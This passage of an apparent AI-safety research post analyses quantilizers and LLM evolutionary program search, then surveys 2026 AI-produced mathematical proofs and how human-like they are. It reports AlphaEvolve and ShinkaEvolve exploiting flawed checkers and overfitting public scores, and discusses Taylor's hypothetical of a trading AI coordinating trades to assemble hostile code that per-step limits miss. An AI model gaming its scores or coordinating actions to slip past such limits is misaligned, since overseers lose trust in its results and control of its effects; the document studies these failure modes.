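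A restriction on the answers themselves is more serious. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) describes a problem about how concentrated a function and its Fourier transform can be. AlphaEvolve and all three methods tested in the paper improved the best bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem to cover more functions and make it easier to optimize, and all three methods reached 0.3482. If the better functions were outside the original class, every method had been giving them probability zero.

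A new prompt can also make a previously improbable step probable. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets. For every point in a finite grid, such a set must contain every other point on some line through that point. The grid has q² points, where q is a perfect square. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve's sets left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of that number, and later reached the full number. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about a million points left out instead of 94,000.

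The researchers could give this hint because mathematicians already knew the answer. For an undiscovered solution, nobody can be sure which target to state. The loop partly solves this problem by giving the model earlier programs as hints, which can make the next change likely even if the model would almost never propose it from the starting prompt.

### How much better is it than plain sampling?

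Researchers disagree about how much the loop saves in practice. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with independent samples from one prompt. They also tested sequential sampling, which shows the model a random selection of earlier working programs without favouring the best ones. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

| Method | Matched or beat ShinkaEvolve | Matched or beat AlphaEvolve |
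|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 4 of 9 problems | 2 of 9 |
| Sequential sampling | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | – | 3 of 9 |

ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. The largest gap was on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Results on most of the other problems were close, partly because a sampled program can itself search through a huge number of candidates. A model may be far more likely to write a program that finds the answer than to write down the answer directly.

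Comparisons by number of proposals can also be unfair, because prompts that contain earlier programs use more tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analyzed 600 runs and found that such comparisons give evolution about six times as many tokens as independent sampling. With equal tokens, and without programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the same task, it was ahead by 23% to 28%.

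This makes some favourable results hard to interpret. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolves programs for managing mobile networks. The evolved programs kept improving over 64 proposals, while plain prompting gained little after the first few. Both methods made the same number of proposals, but they may not have used the same number of tokens. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

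The best way to divide a budget also varies. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a task on which the method that looked worst with one starting point was best with forty. Some newer systems combine search with training on checked answers, but in the tests reported in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), keeping the model fixed and changing only the program worked better than changing the model's weights.

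So on many of these benchmarks, a quantilizer could probably find similar answers in a single round of selection. The evidence that many rounds are needed is stronger for the kissing number and for FunSearch's collection of vectors, where systems that always started from the same program did worse.

### Cheap search can still be far from the base distribution

The number of samples limits the risk in Best-of-N, but not in stepwise search. Keeping the best of 1,000 proposals can multiply an outcome's probability by up to 1,000 at each stage, so over ten stages the density ratio can reach 10³⁰, or about 100 bits. The search uses only 10,000 samples, but the quantilizer's guarantee would allow the expected hidden cost to grow by a factor of 10³⁰.

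Taylor illustrates the problem with two games in which the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution is uniform in each. Quantilizing each game separately at 12.5% means choosing both numbers between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution would choose such a pair one time in 64. If the hidden cost occurs only for these pairs, separate quantilization multiplies the expected cost by 64.

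Quantilizing the pair jointly at 12.5% means choosing uniformly among pairs that add up to at least 1.5. This multiplies the same cost by only 8, but the average total is about 1.67 instead of 1.875. The higher average comes from applying 6 bits of selection instead of 3.

If the hidden cost of a pair is the sum of a cost for each game, the problem disappears. Neither part can grow by more than a factor of 8, so neither can the sum. But Taylor gives an example in which this assumption would be disastrous. An AI buys or sells one Google share every minute, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of 50%. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1. After a million trades, it runs the resulting file as a program.

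If the AI times its sales so that the file contains the code of a hostile AI, no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the whole sequence could require up to a million bits of selection. Assuming that the harms of individual trades simply add up would therefore wrongly imply that the AI does at most twice as much harm as random trading. Quantilizing each trade separately would not by itself produce this file, because the trades would have to be coordinated. Taylor asked whether some weaker assumption could allow separate quantilization while ruling out such coordination.

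Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended the method to sequences of decisions that affect each other, in an approach called quantilal control. It describes the world as a finite list of states. Each action leads to a new state with a known probability, and both the reward and the hidden penalty depend on the state. A reference policy, such as what a person would do, has an average hidden penalty of at most 1. Quantilal control then chooses the policy that maximizes

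expected reward − η × (largest density ratio for any state).

The density ratio compares the share of time the policy spends in a state with the share under the reference policy, usually counting earlier times more heavily. The number η sets the weight of the hidden penalty. Suppose people spend a tenth of their time in a state with reward 1 and the rest in states with reward 0. A policy that could always stay in the rewarding state would have a density ratio of 10 there. That policy would be worth choosing over the human policy if η were below 0.1.

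Quantilal control can account for how one decision affects later ones, which quantilizing each decision separately ignores. Kosoy also proved that an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But the method assumes that the total penalty is a weighted average of penalties that each depend only on the current state. If the state in the trading example records only the latest trade, no ratio exceeds 2 and the method misses the danger. Including the whole file in the state would reveal it, but a million-bit file has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, far too many for the algorithm to handle.

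The same applies to a search over programs. The state has to include the finished program to account for the harm it could do. If the base distribution would reach that program once in 10³⁰ attempts, making it likely still requires a density ratio of around 10³⁰. Quantilal control would penalize the search for this ratio but wouldn't make the search safe.

Flaws in a score can already mislead these systems. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve exploiting loopholes, such as a checker that tested only separate points when the condition was supposed to hold everywhere. Pelleriti and colleagues found that two of the four systems often overfitted to the public score in programming contests. In one case, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

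The developers therefore rely on other protections. FunSearch's functions only assign priorities to points, and the checker confirms that the result is a cap set. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centers only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has determined can run a job. Human experts confirmed that code AlphaEvolve had optimized for running language models was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues leave out tasks that require manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate.

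## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026: how human-like were the proofs?

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months of 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids. On 6 October it released results on hundreds of other problems at once. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November, and in December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

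The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture said that any four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere matches the ordinary sphere smoothly, without creases. According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), OpenAI's model built infinitely many exceptions. It distinguished them from the ordinary sphere using Khovanov homology, a calculation that the topologist Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* describes a different argument, based on counting "monopoles", which OpenAI wrote in the proof-checking language Lean. Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford thinks the work contains new ideas and builds partly on his own research.

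Fast checking of possible counterexamples probably doesn't explain most of AI's record. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, according to djbinder. Fast checking may explain Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's Fable model. The conjecture said that certain polynomial functions can always be reversed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg calls the result exactly what one would expect of AI, because there are many polynomials and machines can easily check them. Some other counterexamples require much more than checking candidates, such as OpenAI's answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, whose paper is 166 pages long.

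### Zeros on Riemann's line

One of the best-documented results came from an unsuccessful August attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them are on the line, and Anthropic reports that Claude raised this bound to 67.2%.

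Claude worked with a quadratic form, a formula that here has positive directions coming from zeros on the line and negative directions coming from zeros off it. The proof uses two totals that mathematicians can estimate without locating each zero. A simple inequality shows how totals can give a count. If a list of numbers has a positive sum S and its squares add up to Q, then

count of positive numbers ≥ S² / Q.

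If a set of numbers has a sum of 10 and their squares sum to 20, at least five of them must be positive. Claude's inequality concerns the rank of the form, but it uses the same two kinds of information.

Claude's proof built on published work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and several mathematicians had recently removed the need for that assumption. Claude combined their results with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Anthropic describes the new step as having the courage to treat the positive and negative directions together.

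A specialist might well have done this, but the probability could still lie anywhere in a wide range. A library of 10,000 papers contains about 50 million pairs, so choosing the right pair at random corresponds to 25.6 bits. Someone who had narrowed the library to 50 papers would have 1,225 pairs to consider, or 10.3 bits. Even if all the tools are known, the probability of combining them depends on how well the base distribution narrows the choice.

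### A vortex that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. The open question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time despite viscosity, which tends to even out the flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers yes for a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force applied to it. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps total energy finite.

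For a fluid of density 1, the equations can be rearranged to give the force:

force = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity. We could choose a motion that reaches infinite speed and calculate the force it needs. Usually that force becomes infinite too, which proves nothing interesting. The hard part is to find a motion for which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

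People had already made progress by a similar route. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down under a smooth force. Scientific American reports that OpenAI solved the full problem with a method similar to theirs, but that its proof for fluids without viscosity was totally different.

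It is unclear how independent the two efforts were. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. But it began its effort after hearing rumours of a solution, and it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Either way, the earlier programme suggests the right specialists were fairly likely to take this approach, though they might have taken much longer to finish.

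### The Riemann hypothesis

thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge outlines the proof. It descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Arguments of that kind rely on a simple limit. If a nonzero polynomial of degree D vanishes m times at each of N points, then

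N × m ≤ D.

A polynomial of degree 1,000 can vanish at up to 1,000 points, but if it vanishes with multiplicity 50 at each point, there can be at most 20 of them. Higher multiplicity therefore gives a tighter bound on the number of points. Multiplicity is hard to define for whole numbers because it involves something like differentiating them.

Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting in the real problem. There they tried chaining theta lifts, which are an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but also wondered what else the length could have been. If that length was the natural choice once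 someone had thought of chaining the lifts, then most of what made the idea improbable was the decision to chain them.

The letter's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, so Claude and Alpöge had another AI system's work to build on. A model trained only on human writing would not have had that starting point.

The proof is also extremely long, at 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Claude's description of it in ordinary language takes up more than 250,000 pages. But a system that checks its work as it goes can build a very long proof from fairly ordinary steps, as in program search, so length alone doesn't make the ideas foreign to people. Alpöge also expects others to greatly simplify the argument.

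A person may also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a proof of more than 900 pages without AI assistance. thezvi reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If it turns out to be sound, a person will have proved the hypothesis within about a year of the AI proof, so the probability of a human solution could hardly have been negligible.

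### Familiar tricks and foreign ingredients

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognizes a favourite trick in two solutions from OpenAI's October release. The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of smooth space, with an object from ergodic theory. The solutions also use two earlier papers that had applied the trick, and they address problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Sauer still calls the solutions deeply creative.

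Jonathan Keating of Oxford makes a similar judgement about OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Keating says in Hindustan Times that the proof uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, Keating found "completely different ingredients" in the proof of the full hypothesis.

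One of ten results that OpenAI announced in August concerns how tightly balls can be packed in 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognized an idea in it and told Scientific American that OpenAI had effectively plagiarized his research. If he is right, an important part of the solution already existed in human work.

Other sources emphasize what was new. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to "clever new ideas" in the October papers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that experts had missed a surprising construction behind one of the year's AI results. The result appears to be OpenAI's disproof in May of the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946 and concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

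Within a week of seeing that construction, people had adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also found independent reuse of the method behind one of the August results. These cases show that people could understand the ideas, which is much easier than coming up with them.

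Nobody can yet judge how human-like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is. Terence Tao of UCLA had said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. James Maynard of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof is a deep conceptual advance and how much relies on existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what it is. The proof is hard to understand partly because of its length and format.

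*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs more systematically, using the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. It finds that AI proofs are more likely to diverge from the human ones when the proof is more complex. But another person's proofs might also differ from Euclid's. For a quantilizer, p covers every correct proof in any style, so an unusual proof is only weak evidence that people would rarely find any correct proof.

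### How much searching it took

The next table gives the developers' published figures for search effort. The August figures come from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and from Anthropic, and the October figures come from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives the time spent on the November proof.

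| Result | Search effort | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | About $2,000 of tokens in total | People prepared the manuscripts with the model |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | 650 failed ideas, then about 60 subagents for a day and a half; 31 million output tokens in all | Mostly encouragement |
| Fluids without viscosity, September | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours | Staff chose the problem |
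| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents at once; 88 hours; 2.7 million messages; 130 billion output tokens | Staff assigned versions of the problem and shared useful results between groups |
| October release | The equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average | Usually one prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | About six weeks | Alpöge chose the direction |

The Navier–Stokes search used about 4,200 times as many output tokens as the work on the zeta function. OpenAI researchers estimated that it cost millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. At three quarters of a word per token, a mathematician writing 2,000 words of working a day would need more than 130,000 years to produce as much text. A thousand mathematicians would need over 130 years, and the problem had been open for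 about 90. The search therefore produced roughly as much text as a whole field might have written while the problem was open, though much of it was probably repetitive.

Sheer effort is a weaker explanation for the October results, because three hours of ChatGPT Pro is very little compared with the years people had spent on many of these problems. Similarly, The Decoder reports that GPT 5.6 Pro, a public model, twice solved a problem on its first attempt after the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time on it.

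Few developers publish success rates. Epoch AI quotes Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not". It also tested five AI systems on open problems with a budget of $300 each. The table converts the available rates to bits of surprisal.

| Test | Success rate | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem, single attempts | 48% | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's October release | 372 of about 4,000 | 3.4 |
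| GPT-6 Astra in Epoch AI's test | 3% | 5.1 |
| Four other systems in Epoch AI's test | 0% | – |

Only the top row gives a rate for repeated attempts at one problem, and it is poorly sourced. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats it from commentary about the model. The other rates are shares of a set of problems, so OpenAI's model might solve the 372 nearly every time and have almost no chance at the rest. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model could not solve.

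All these rates describe trained models, so they don't measure p under a human-like prior. A system that solves a problem in 48% of attempts hardly needs a quantilizer, but the same solution could have a probability of one in a trillion under a model that only imitates people.

### Breadth, courage and training

One interpretation is that people could have found the solutions and lacked only the time and breadth to do so. The published ingredients, the similar methods in the Navier–Stokes work and Sauer's recognition of an old trick all support this. It seems likely for the August bound on zeta zeros, whose fairly short proof combined known results.

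Breadth matters because a solution may need knowledge that no single person has. Suppose a solution requires expertise in three subjects, each known to one mathematician in 1,000, and knowing one subject makes a person no more likely to know another. Only one mathematician in a billion would know all three. With 100,000 mathematicians in the world, almost certainly nobody would know enough to find the solution.

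An accurate imitation of individual mathematicians would reproduce this gap. A language model may have been trained on text about all three subjects, but if it predicts human authors well, it will rarely write as someone who knows them all. A solution could therefore be improbable under a human-like prior even if mathematicians had missed it only for lack of breadth. A base distribution that imitated large collaborations would make such solutions more likely, because the collaborators could pool what they know.

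A faithful imitator would also inherit people's pessimism. Anthropic says that Claude was sceptical at first, possibly because it had learned from its training text that open problems are hard and AI models are limited. A staff member who was not a mathematician kept sending messages such as "keep going", and this seems to have helped. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the October prompts told the model to resolve each problem even if it was open. If people's main obstacle was reluctance to try, changing the prompt might make a solution much more likely without further training.

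The other interpretation gives most of the credit to training. Reinforcement learning can make an answer common even if its probability was once negligible, and the developers' strongest models are far from pure imitators. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI used a model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and that was still improving as its training continued. If such training supplied the key ideas, the model's success would give no reason to expect a quantilizer based on human writing to succeed too. But it also wouldn't show that people were unlikely to have those ideas, since a model can arrive in a different way at something a person would also have found.

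The two interpretations make different predictions about a model trained only to predict human text from before a solution appeared. Researchers could give such a model the problem and estimate the probability of each key idea, given the ones before it. For the zeta result, they could measure how often the model proposed using Bombieri's paper and, when it did, how often it then treated the positive and negative directions together. Finding all the key ideas might be practical if they total about 30 bits, but would be far from practical at 60 bits.

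They would also need to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, giving each version the same number of attempts. The earlier, predictive version might assign a solution a low probability only because it imitates mathematicians badly, as the small models trained on old text do. If the predictive version found the ideas at a usable rate, that would be good evidence that the solution did not depend on the later training.

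OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements do not report either measurement, but the companies have released some of the material needed to make them. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the October results, and Anthropic has released detailed transcripts of the zeta work. Researchers could use these to identify the key ideas and test them on any predictive model whose training text ends before August 2026.
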